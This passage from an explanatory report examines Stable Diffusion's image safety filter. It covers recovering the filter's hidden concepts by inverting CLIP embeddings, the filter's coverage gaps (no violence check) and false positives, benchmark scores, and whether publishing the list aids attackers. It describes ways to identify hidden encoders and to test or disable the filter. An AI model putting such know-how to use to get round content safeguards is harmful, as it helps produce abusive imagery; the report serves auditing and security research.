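CLIP's text encoder learned from image captions, so its embeddings may preserve different details from those of encoders built for text search. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested several such encoders, including CLIP ViT-L/14, the one behind Stable Diffusion's stored vectors. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from embeddings and then tried it on thousands of short descriptions, many of them of unlikely scenes. It never re-encoded its guesses to correct them. For ViT-L/14, it got 28.5% exactly right on average, not counting descriptions with numbers or negations, but the results varied enormously with the type of description:

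| Type of description | Exactly recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 81.8 |
| "a cat yawning" | 71.6 |
| "a cat and a dog" | 48.4 |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 37.2 |
| "a cat" | 33.0 |
| "an orange cat to the left of a dog" | 14.0 |
| "two cats and four dogs" | 0.0 |

The shortest descriptions did worse than some longer ones, so length alone doesn't explain these results. The language model was trained on full captions and tended to add details, such as placing a tarantula in a hand. A dictionary attack would have avoided this problem, because "a cat" is among the easiest phrases to list and check. The low figure for the shortest descriptions therefore comes from the language model's tendency to add details and isn't evidence that the embeddings lack the information.

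The length of the embedding isn't the limit either. SBERT, an encoder trained only on text, also produces 768 numbers, and the same procedure recovered 41.6% of the descriptions from its embeddings. Recovery reached 92.9% when Kamath and colleagues trained an encoder specifically to preserve whole sentences in 1,024 numbers.

Describing a blocked concept in a long, complicated phrase may not help protect it from recovery. Kamath and colleagues found that when a kind of detail could not be recovered from the text embedding, the model also did poorly at matching that detail to pictures. A phrase that is hard to recover because CLIP loses its details would therefore probably also be poor at detecting those details. This is an inference, as they did not test safety filters.

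### Hardened encoders are easier to invert

Changing a single letter in a text can shift its CLIP embedding considerably. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP text encoders to resist such changes by altering characters in the training texts and adjusting the encoder until each altered text landed close to the unaltered text's original embedding. This training raised ViT-L/14's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 44.5% to 63.2% when one character in each article was changed to cause errors.

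The researchers then checked whether the hardened encoders were also easier to invert. They encoded 100 image captions with the original and the hardened version of three encoders. For each embedding, a program started from random tokens and changed them step by step to bring their embedding closer to the target. The hardened versions gave better reconstructions on all four measures:

| Encoder | Version | Similarity to the target | Words recovered (%) | Tokens recovered (%) | BLEU |
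|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | original | 0.89 | 34.4 | 38.9 | 8.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | hardened | 0.95 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | original | 0.86 | 33.5 | 34.1 | 8.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | hardened | 0.93 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | original | 0.94 | 43.7 | 48.1 | 5.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | hardened | 0.96 | 54.8 | 60.6 | 12.2 |

The similarity column shows how close the embedding of the reconstruction is to that of the original caption. The next two columns give the share of the caption's words and tokens that appear in the reconstruction, in any order. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when more sequences of words match, so the low values mean that the program found many of the words but rarely put them in the right order. Of the three original encoders, ViT-g/14 has the highest similarity but the lowest BLEU.

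None of the four measures counts exact recoveries, and only about half of the words could be recovered even from the hardened encoders. The sample of 100 captions is also small. But recovery improved on every measure for every encoder, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Losing the word order would protect a long caption far better than a short blocked concept, because two words have only two possible orders and anyone with the encoder can test both. The researchers did not test phrases that short, so it is unknown how much hardening would help an attacker in that case.

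Text is probably easier to recover from a hardened encoder because the search depends on small steps. With the original encoder, a minor change to the text can move the embedding in an unpredictable direction, which makes it hard to tell which change would help. A hardened encoder responds more smoothly, so the steps lead more reliably towards the original words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues expected this because researchers had already found that pictures are easier to reconstruct from hardened image models.

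Developers who harden a text encoder therefore face a trade-off, because hardening can also make its stored vectors easier to turn back into text. This would hardly matter for Stable Diffusion's filter, since a word list was enough to recover most of its concepts with the original encoder. The filter would also gain little from a hardened text encoder, because it never processes text while running. The trade-off matters more for a system that also checks users' prompts and stores longer phrases.

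Keeping the original encoder may not fully avoid the problem. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the hardened version to imitate the original's embeddings, so someone could search with the hardened encoder and check the results with the original. They did not report testing this approach.

### When recovery fails or has no text to find

None of these methods can work if the developer never releases the vectors. When a company runs its filter on its own servers and returns only a yes or no, users have no vectors to compare their guesses with. This follows from how the methods work, not from an experiment. Users can still submit pictures and learn which ones the filter blocks, but the inversion experiments don't test whether enough of these answers would let someone reconstruct a stored vector.

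An unknown encoder is a weaker protection. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, reviewed several inversion methods and found that all of them needed either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) describes a method that uses such pairs to train a substitute for the hidden encoder. Earlier methods needed between 100,000 and five million samples, according to *ALGEN* (2025), which presents a method that works with far fewer.

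Attackers can also find out which encoder a system uses. Raelijohn and colleagues did this for document search systems that returned only an unordered set of results. They ran the same queries through several known encoders and ruled out each one that retrieved different documents. The method works only if the right encoder is among the candidates and the document collection is public. An attacker with a filter's stored vectors could identify the encoder more easily, since a single exact match from a word list would confirm it.

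Keeping the encoder private may not protect the texts if many of their embeddings leak. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one, without matching pairs or access to the unknown encoder. Their program learned the translation from the overall arrangement of the two sets of embeddings. The translations were close enough to reveal topics and other information about the hidden texts, but their accuracy varied. On medical records, the correct embedding was the nearest of 8,192 to the translated one in 60% of cases for one pair of encoders and in 1% for another.

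Jha and colleagues used a million embeddings from each encoder by default, whereas Stable Diffusion's filter contains 20 vectors. So few vectors seem very unlikely to show how a whole embedding space is arranged, though this is an inference and not a measured result. A developer who trained a private pair of CLIP encoders and published only the image encoder would therefore make the exact words much harder to recover. Anyone might still be able to identify the subject of each concept by encoding a large collection of pictures and looking at those closest to each stored vector.

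A trained classifier head, such as LAION's detector, has no phrase to recover. The nearest equivalent to inversion is generating a typical input for one of its labels. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes Text Revealer, which does this for text classifiers, for instance by producing text typical of a four-star review. The same approach applied to an image filter could at best produce a typical unsafe picture or reveal something about the training examples.

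Feeding single words to such a classifier would not be a reliable shortcut either, because the modality gap may leave its scores for words with very little meaning. Both points about image classifiers are again inferences from how these classifiers work. To find out what such a filter blocks, an auditor has to run it on pictures or examine the examples it learned from.

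## What does the filter miss, and what does it wrongly block?

All 17 blocked concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter concern nudity and sex, so the filter never checks an image for violence or gore. Rando and colleagues had generated pictures of killings and of a starving, injured child, and the filter let them through. The recovered list showed that the filter had no violent concept to compare the pictures with, so the cause was not a threshold set too high.

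Without the list, someone who saw a violent image pass could not tell whether the filter had a concept for violence that failed to match or had no such concept at all. These are different faults:

| | Coverage error | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | No concept exists for this kind of harm | A concept exists, but the image scores on the wrong side of the threshold |
| Result | Harmful images pass | Harmful images pass, or the filter blocks harmless ones |
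| Effect of lowering the thresholds | More blocked images, but not specifically the harmful ones | Fewer harmful images pass, but the filter blocks more harmless ones |
| How to find it | Read the list of concepts | Test the filter on labelled images |

The special-care rule doesn't help the filter block violence. A violent picture of a child can match a special-care concept, but the match only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts. Rando and colleagues found that violent pictures of children also pass the filter. They also generated realistic pictures of public figures in invented scenes, which no concept on the list covers.

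People who rely on the filter's warning could easily overestimate what the filter covers. The warning mentions not-safe-for-work content, a term that *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) applies to sexual, violent and otherwise offensive material. *InGuard* (2026), which proposes a safeguard inside the image generator, describes the filter more narrowly as one for sexual content and notes that the coverage of gore needs separate evaluation.

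### Harmless pictures that the filter blocks

The list of concepts doesn't reveal measurement errors, because these depend on which pictures CLIP places near each concept. For example, Rando and colleagues generated 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool, and the filter blocked eight. When they replaced him with Joe Biden, the actress Penélope Cruz, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman, it blocked none.

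The pictures of Trump were close to the concept "nsfw", whose embedding may have picked up associations unrelated to nudity. The test shows that such errors happen, but not how common they are. With only fifteen images, the true rate for this scene could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. Rando and colleagues also report abstract images that were close to both blocked and special-care concepts.

Leu and colleagues measured false positives on a larger scale. They ran three classifiers on photographs that they took to be harmless, so every flagged photograph counted as an error. One classifier was Stable Diffusion's filter, which they call "CLIP-distance". The second was LAION's detector, and the third, NSFW-CNN, was an image classifier that doesn't use CLIP. The photographs came from three public collections:

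| Photographs | Number tested | Stable Diffusion's filter | LAION's detector | NSFW-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without people (PASS) | 11,685 | 131 (1.1%) | 1 (0.01%) | 10 (0.1%) |
| With people, everyday scenes (MSCOCO) | 11,628 | 144 (1.2%) | 249 (2.1%) | 49 (0.4%) |
| With people, from web pages (GCC) | 11,106 | 520 (4.7%) | 834 (7.5%) | 68 (0.6%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. The audit gives 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on the pictures without people, which doesn't match 10 errors in 11,685. All three classifiers made the most errors on the web photographs. Leu and colleagues suggest that this collection had looser entry rules and may contain more pictures that resemble unsafe ones.

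Even a false-positive rate of 1.1% can block many harmless pictures, because they usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 1 in 100 generated images is sexual and that the filter catches 80% of those. Out of 10,000 images, it would correctly block 80 and wrongly block about 109 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of the blocked images would be harmless. The real proportion for Stable Diffusion may differ, since the audit used photographs rather than generated images.

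### Who is in the wrongly blocked pictures

Leu and colleagues also compared groups of people, using labels that annotators had assigned by appearance. For Stable Diffusion's filter, the percentages of harmless photographs flagged were:

| People in the photograph | Web photographs (%) | Everyday scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Men | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Lighter skin | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Darker skin | 1.6 | 0.7 |
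| Children (0–14) | 9.1 | no data |
| Young people (15–29) | 6.8 | no data |
| Adults (30–64) | 4.0 | no data |
| Older people (65 and over) | 5.8 | no data |

The audit's main conclusion is that these classifiers flag women more often than men. The evidence comes mostly from LAION's detector, which flagged 18.5% of the web photographs of women and 0.7% of those of men. Stable Diffusion's filter had a gap of 1.4 percentage points on the same photographs and almost none on the everyday scenes. Applying the audit's conclusion to every filter built on CLIP would therefore overstate the gap in Stable Diffusion's filter.

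In both collections, the filter flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. However, the rates for darker skin are based on very few errors (17 of 1,048 web photographs and 10 of 1,358 everyday scenes). Leu and colleagues advise caution because their data contained about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin.

The classifiers flagged pictures of children at a higher rate than those of any other age group. (This comes from the audit's table of results. In its text, the highest group is young people.) Many of the flagged pictures showed babies in nappies or without clothes. Leu and colleagues could not explain why the rate for children was so high.

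Some of the extra errors that Stable Diffusion's filter makes on harmless pictures of children may result from deliberate caution. Its special-care rule lowers the score needed to block a picture of a child, and one of the recovered blocked concepts refers to a child. This can't be the full explanation, because NSFW-CNN has no such rule and also flagged children more than any other group.

The list also helps explain why Stable Diffusion's filter reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts during the audit. Leu and colleagues found which parts of a picture mattered by covering random regions and checking how the result changed. The other two classifiers flagged none of the pictures that showed only food.

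Leu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had revealed the 17 concepts, although Rando and colleagues had published them in 2022. Leu's group guessed from the food pictures that some concepts stood for similarly shaped objects. Six of the recovered concepts are names of body parts, which fits that guess. With the published list, Leu's group could have looked up which concept each picture had matched.

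In their audit, Leu and colleagues did not measure false negatives, the harmful images that a classifier lets through, because they had no reliable collection of labelled sexual images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping one. Their results can't show which of the three classifiers is best, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have had a perfect score.

### How well the filter recognises sexual images

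Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to test classifiers on both kinds of error. They used 158 search terms to collect images from LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from the web, and from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of the researchers labelled the images. After they removed those they could not classify, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

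The categories came from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. The researchers often disagreed about what was unsafe, with an agreement score of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Some of a classifier's apparent errors on UnsafeBench may therefore be disagreements about the label, and small differences between classifiers mean little.

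Qu and colleagues worked out from documentation and training data which categories each classifier was meant to detect, and scored it only on those. They assumed that three visual language models, which answer questions about pictures, covered all 11. The scores below are for sexual content:

| Classifier | Categories covered | F1, all images | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
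| Stable Diffusion's filter | 1 | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NudeNet, a detector of nudity | 1 | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| LAION's detector | 2 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| The classifier with five heads | 5 | 0.757 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Q16 | 9 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| LLaVA (visual language model) | 11 | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP (visual language model) | 11 | 0.777 | 0.796 | 0.757 |
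| GPT-4V (visual language model) | 11 | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.827 |

F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe images that a classifier flags, with precision, the share of flagged images that are unsafe. It is 1 when the classifier makes no errors.

By this measure, Stable Diffusion's filter was the best of the older classifiers at recognising sexual content, although it was not trained on labelled examples. On real images, only GPT-4V did better. On AI-generated images, which it was built to check, it fell behind all three visual language models and the classifier with five heads, which had been trained on AI-generated images. NudeNet and LAION's detector, which had been trained on real images, also did worse on generated images. Qu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the quality, style and layout of generated images.

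An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes more often. A score of 0.785 could come from a filter that catches 65% of sexual images and is correct for 99% of the images it flags, which would let many sexual images through. It could also come from one that catches 99% of sexual images but is correct for only 65% of the images it flags, which would block many harmless ones.

The score also needs a baseline. Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, report that the sexual category contains 683 unsafe and 371 safe images. Blocking all of them would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 683/1,054 = 0.65, so

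$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.648 \times 1}{0.648 + 1} \approx 0.786$$

If Qu and colleagues scored the same images, Stable Diffusion's filter did no better on F1 than a program that blocks everything. The filter is more selective than that, since it passed about 99% of the audit's pictures without people. But F1 doesn't count harmless images that pass, and almost two thirds of the images in this category are unsafe, so blocking everything scores well.

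Panchal and colleagues tested several newer classifiers on these 1,054 images. They work for the company that makes KidsNanny, a commercial filter for children's devices and platforms, and nobody has independently checked their results. FalconsAI, a widely available classifier, missed more than 59% of the unsafe images. Google's safety model ShieldGemma 2 had 64.8% accuracy and an F1 of 0.767. LlavaGuard, an openly available safety model, had 80.4% accuracy and an F1 of 0.846.

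The accuracy and F1 scores imply that ShieldGemma 2 missed about 11% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged about 80% of the safe ones, while LlavaGuard missed about 17% and wrongly flagged about 25%. These false-positive rates are far higher than those in the audit, probably because the safe images came from searches for unsafe material and many closely resembled unsafe ones. Results also depend on the settings; ShieldGemma 2's developers reported an F1 of only 0.642 on this category.

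### Wider coverage does not remove measurement errors

Visual language models can reduce coverage errors because a developer can describe a new category in words. GPT-4V had an F1 of 0.738 for violence, which Stable Diffusion's filter doesn't check. GPT-4V's overall F1 on UnsafeBench was 0.709, compared with 0.559 for InstructBLIP and 0.549 for LLaVA.

GPT-4V's scores depended on how Qu and colleagues phrased the question. It scored 0.61 when they asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 and 0.71 when they included definitions of unsafe content, so they asked three times and took the majority answer. Classifying 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes, which made GPT-4V impractical for large collections at the time.

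Classifiers can perform badly even on categories they cover, such as hateful images. Q16 missed 31% of these and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe images in that category. GPT-4V missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. Both classified the same 58 hateful images as safe, including some with well-known extremist symbols. The average F1 among classifiers covering each category was below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm, compared with nearly 0.8 for sexual and shocking content.

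Qu and colleagues then built their own classifier, PerspectiveVision. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench to report whether an image is unsafe and in which category. During training, they varied the list of categories in the instructions, sometimes leaving out an unsafe image's category and labeling the image safe. This taught the model to flag only the listed categories, so users can choose which ones to block.

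They compared it with two simpler ways of training a classifier on CLIP embeddings and with GPT-4V, which they did not train. The test images were the remaining 20% of UnsafeBench and five other collections:

| Classifier | F1 on UnsafeBench | Mean F1 on the other collections |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with trained classifier heads | 0.859 | 0.70 |
| CLIP with tuned text vectors, as in Q16 | 0.687 | 0.80 |
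| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.79 |

The last column is the plain mean of the five published scores. Qu and colleagues report different averages for three of the four classifiers, including 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but PerspectiveVision has the highest average either way. The margin is small, and the five collections cover only some of the 11 categories.

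The trained classifier heads did best on UnsafeBench and worst elsewhere. They had learned to recognise one collection's images and labels, and much of what they learned didn't transfer to other collections. A developer who tests filters only on images from the same source as their training data could therefore choose the wrong one.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The same two kinds of error appear in newer evaluations. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, reports that one image filter detected pornographic pictures well but was less effective in other risk categories.

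Even for sexual content, newer classifiers can miss many images. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini on a varied set of 36,000 generated unsafe images. The classifiers missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images. These are measurement errors, since such classifiers are meant to detect sexual content. The researchers generated the images to study how classifiers fail, so miss rates in ordinary use may be lower. The worst rate is almost nine times the best, so replacing an old filter with a newer model doesn't guarantee a low miss rate.

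The number of harmful images that get through also depends on the generator. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave the same unsafe requests to seven image generators with their external safeguards switched off. For one set of detailed requests, an average of 28% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were unsafe, compared with 61% from Janus Pro, a model that combines language understanding with image generation. The gap was partly because Stable Diffusion often misinterpreted complicated requests and produced garbled pictures. A filter that missed 10% of unsafe images would let through about 3 unsafe images for every 100 generated by Stable Diffusion and 6 for every 100 generated by Janus Pro.

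Coverage gaps now extend to pictures that show nothing shocking. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, studied images that are dangerous because of what people can do with them, such as forged records, fake app screens and diagrams of harmful procedures. They tested detectors on 500 such images and on 200 harmless images of the same types:

| Detector | Harmful images caught (%) | Harmless images flagged (%) |
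|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6 | 0 |
| ImageGuard | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0 | 0 |
| Shieldstral | 44.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL with a general safety policy | 49.8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 with a general safety policy | 62.6 | 0 |

LlavaGuard caught about 83% of the sexual images in the tests by Panchal and colleagues but almost none of these images. ShieldGemma 2 flagged harmful and harmless images at nearly the same rate, so its warnings didn't help tell them apart. The last column shows zeros, but with only 200 harmless images, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

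Llama Guard 4 caught almost three times as many harmful images when it received the prompt along with the image. A fake bank record can look just like a real one, and the prompt may be the only evidence of what someone wants it for. Stable Diffusion's filter examines only the finished image, so a longer list of concepts would not give it that evidence.

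## Does revealing the list help attackers more than defenders?

Revealing the list of concepts that Stable Diffusion's filter blocks gave attackers little they didn't already have. People who build applications on the filter learned more from the list, most importantly that the filter doesn't check for violence. It is less clear who would benefit more from revealing the list when a company runs a filter on its own servers and keeps the vectors private.

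The answer depends on the threat model, meaning who the attacker is, what they have access to and what they want. Here the attacker wants a picture that the filter is supposed to block. Someone who only wants to avoid seeing such pictures by accident is not an attacker, and the filter works equally well for them whether or not the list is public.

If a filter scans prompts, its list of blocked words shows users which words to avoid. Stable Diffusion's filter doesn't check the prompt, so its list is less useful to an attacker. It mainly reveals which subjects the filter's concepts cover and which they don't.

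### What the list adds to an attacker's access

Someone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can remove the filter, so they don't need to get past it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. In *Is there a way to remove the NSFW filter?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user says this takes a single line of code. The Diffusers library later added a simple setting for switching the filter off. In *Lesson 9 official topic*, a thread on a machine-learning course's forum, the person who announced the setting to students said it was only for experiments and research and warned that public use might breach the model's licence.

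The list does not help this kind of attacker, who is also responsible for some of the worst misuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A visitor to a website that runs the published filter can't remove it, but they can download the same filter and test pictures on it without the website's operator seeing. The downloaded copy is far more useful for this than the list, because it calculates a score for every concept and the list would only add the concepts' names. One user in the Hugging Face discussion posted all 20 scores for each of two pictures, with the concepts identified only by number. The highest scores among the blocked concepts were −0.033 and −0.023, so both pictures passed.

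The list also shows that violence is not among the blocked concepts, but this saves an attacker only a few trials, because they could find that out by requesting a violent picture, as Rando and colleagues did.

An attacker has much less information if the service keeps its vectors private, because they can only send requests to the provider and see what comes back. The provider can check customers' identities, monitor requests, close accounts and fix a gap for all its users at once. A leaked list is more valuable to the attacker here than in the other two situations, because it would save them trials that the provider might have noticed.

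| | Own copy of the model | Hosted service, published filter | Hosted service, private vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can do without the list | Remove the filter | Study a copy offline | Send requests that the provider can monitor |
| What the list adds for the attacker | Nothing | A few trials saved | Gaps revealed without trials that might attract attention |
| What the list adds for defenders | Builders learn what they must check themselves | The operator and its customers learn the same | Customers and auditors can compare the provider's claims with its list |
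| Who can close a gap | Whoever runs the copy | The operator, by adding other checks | The provider |

Any filter that gives one score to the whole image can overlook a small unsafe part, and an attacker can exploit this weakness without knowing the list.

The boundary between the first two situations is not sharp. Replicate, a company that runs AI models for its customers, turns on a safety checker for people who use the image generators SDXL and Flux through its website, according to its *Safety checking* page. Customers who connect their own software to the service can turn the checker off, because it sometimes blocks harmless pictures. These developers then decide whether their applications have a filter, and they need to know what it covers.

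### The case for secrecy

The developers gave two reasons for hiding the concepts. According to the description that natolambert proposed for the model's page, the aim was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people responsible for the model at Hugging Face, they heard instead that the concepts were hidden to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers accepted this as a valid point but thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it.

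Developers can spare users explicit words without keeping the list secret. They can put the words behind a warning, or describe the categories without using them. The user who asked for "broad hints" wanted only such a description, and pointed out that some people want to be sure that certain things won't be generated, while others want to know whether the filter hides too much. The developers could have told both groups in one sentence that the filter checks for nudity and sex, becomes stricter when a picture shows a child, and ignores violence.

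That sentence would have conflicted with the other reason, though, because attackers could have learned about the gap from it. The best argument for hiding the list is that, although a determined person will recover it, most people who might misuse an image generator are not determined, and a small obstacle may be enough to put them off. Secrecy also gives a developer time to improve the filter. Rando and colleagues published the concepts on 3 October 2022, 42 days after Stability AI released the model to the public on 22 August.

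*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) examines when this kind of delay is worth having. Swire uses the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in, but a trespasser who survives knows where the pit is and can tell others. Hiding a defence works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly and share what they learn. Swire argues that attackers can do this with packaged software, and the same is true of a filter that anyone can download.

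The example also suggests that a secret lasts longer if the defender can change it or if attackers can't tell when they have triggered it. A defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks, just as a hosted service can change its blocked concepts without telling anyone. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without noticing. Stable Diffusion's filter resembles the pit, because users can tell from the black picture that they have set it off. Quietly recording suspicious requests is more like using the camera, and a provider can keep the details of that monitoring secret even if it publishes what it blocks.

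The argument about small obstacles is sound, but it mostly supports shipping the filter on by default. A casual user of Stable Diffusion has to find out how to disable the filter and then do it, and hiding the blocked words doesn't make that harder. Someone who won't change one line of code is also unlikely to download a filter and study its scores.

### Is a concept list like a key?

Rando and colleagues based their case against secrecy on a principle from cryptography, which Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883 as the second of six requirements for military ciphers. He wrote that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, in which a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The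 principle doesn't require designers to publish a design, only to make one that would still be secure if the enemy had it.

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, so a defender of the hidden list could argue that the list is the filter's key. Kerckhoffs's third requirement, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than algorithms. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage when one leaks. And if a key is random, its owner can calculate how hard it is to guess.

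A concept list is easier to guess than a random key because the filter stores a separate vector for each concept, which lets an attacker confirm the concepts one at a time. If, for simplicity, all 17 blocked concepts were single words from a list of 10,000, the attacker would need to encode only those 10,000 words, even though there would be 10,000<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>68</sup> possible combinations. A random 128-bit key has far fewer possible values, 2<sup>128</sup> or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, but it normally has to be guessed whole.

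Changing the list is also harder than changing a cipher's key, because a new concept changes which pictures the filter blocks. The developer has to set a threshold for it and test the filter again. A new phrase that means almost the same as the old one is about as easy to guess. Developers also cannot change the list in copies that people have already downloaded. Every copy contains the same vectors, so concepts that one person recovers from one copy are the same in all the others.

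The list also differs from a cipher key in who needs to know it. Two people can use a cipher safely without knowing anyone else's key, but a company that builds an application on a filter can't judge its risks without knowing what the filter covers. The list is therefore part of the system's design, which under Kerckhoffs's principle should be able to become public without harm.

This doesn't settle the matter, because a filter has nothing besides its list that could serve as a key. A good cipher remains secure when the enemy knows everything but the key, while an image filter makes mistakes even when its list is secret. The post from Princeton allows for such cases. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to keep the ship's route secret. Arguably, filter developers are in the same position and should hide what they can.

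The comparison to a ship's secret route fits a private filter better than a published one. An enemy can't try thousands of routes to find the ship, and the navy can choose a different route next time. Anyone can test the published filter as often as they like, and its design stays the same.

### The case for openness

Openness helps only if someone can use the information to improve a defence. Swire later turned this into a model of how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, disclosure benefits defenders more when a system has many outside users, there is no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to make them all adopt a defence. Stable Diffusion meets all three conditions. Its developers could not brief everyone who had downloaded the model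 or make them add a check for violence.

Rando and colleagues argue that the filter's lack of documentation kept builders from assessing the risks and adding stronger filters where they needed them. A builder of a children's drawing app who read only the warning about not-safe-for-work content could have assumed that the filter blocked gore. With the list, the builder would know to look for a second filter.

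A private service has fewer outside defenders, and its operator could show auditors or business customers the full list under a confidentiality agreement. The case for publishing every word is therefore weaker there, although customers still need to know which categories the service checks.

Rando and colleagues also worry that hidden lists could conceal censorship. They point out that OpenAI had described the filter for its image generator DALL·E only in general terms, without naming the blocked concepts. Their source for the censorship concern is a post by Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, whose own model came with a hidden list. Such a list could be used for censorship, because a vector for a politician's name or a protest slogan would be one more row of 768 numbers that nobody could recognise by looking at the file.

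Revealing the list can dispel suspicions about a developer as well as confirm them. Stable Diffusion's filter had blocked harmless pictures of Donald Trump but not of Joe Biden, and without the list it would have been reasonable to suspect deliberate censorship. The recovered list contained no political concepts, and Rando and colleagues used it to trace the blocks to the concept "nsfw".

Secrecy also hurts people whose harmless pictures the filter blocks. In mauricio-repetto's *NSFW for chest xrays*, a user adding small amounts of noise to chest X-rays got many warnings and asked whether anyone could explain them. Participants in the Hugging Face discussion about removing the filter reported warnings for fractals, a sun wearing sunglasses and the model's own sample prompt, an astronaut riding a horse. One wanted to see the scores and adjust the strictness, with a minimum setting to keep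 out the worst content, while another removed the check.

These are anecdotes from people who had a reason to complain, and the underlying fault is that the filter blocks harmless pictures. With the list, users would have known which concept a picture had matched, and some might have adjusted the filter instead of disabling it, but the fault would have remained.

### Evidence of harm and benefit since 2022

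There appears to be no direct evidence that publishing the concepts caused harm. No known study compares misuse before and after October 2022, and there is no documented case of someone using the list to get a harmful picture past a filter. This is weak reassurance, because people who misuse a model at home rarely report it, and Casper and colleagues note that real-world use of open-weight models is hard to track. Even a rise in misuse would be hard to attribute to the paper, because when the paper came out, the model had been public for only six weeks and the list was already in LAION's repository.

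The benefits are easier to trace, at least among researchers. By November 2022, Stöckl's *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* had cited the finding that the filter ignores violence and gore. Stöckl generated pictures for a large set of terms and examined which terms triggered the filter; 4,620 pictures, or 1.76%, came out black. Stöckl, too, complained that the filter was poorly documented. In 2024, Qu and colleagues described the filter by its sensitive concepts, naming several, and tested it only on sexual content. Testing it on violence as well would have measured its performance on something its developers did not design it to detect.

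Application developers had the most to gain from learning what Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocks, but they don't seem to have heard. *Using Stable Diffusion with Python* (Zhu, 2024), a handbook for developers, states in its section on turning off the checker that it keeps out "NSFW, violent, or unsafe content". Rando and colleagues had shown almost two years earlier that violent pictures pass. Replicate likewise tells customers that the checker for SDXL and Flux prevents pictures of nudity and violence. Published code for running SDXL on Replicate loads Stable Diffusion's checker. If the service still uses it, the statement about violence is wrong.

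Neither example shows that anyone was harmed, and two documents can't establish how common the mistake is. But they do show that outsiders can make a list public in a research paper without changing the instructions that builders read.

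## What did developers change after the concepts were recovered?

There appears to be no public record of the developers of Stable Diffusion's filter changing it because of the recovered list, though they admitted in 2022 that it had weaknesses. In June 2026, its model card still left most questions about the filter unanswered. Later changes in how developers and lawmakers deal with harmful images had other causes. The most far-reaching is an EU ban that followed a scandal over nude pictures made with the chatbot Grok.

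### From release to disclosure

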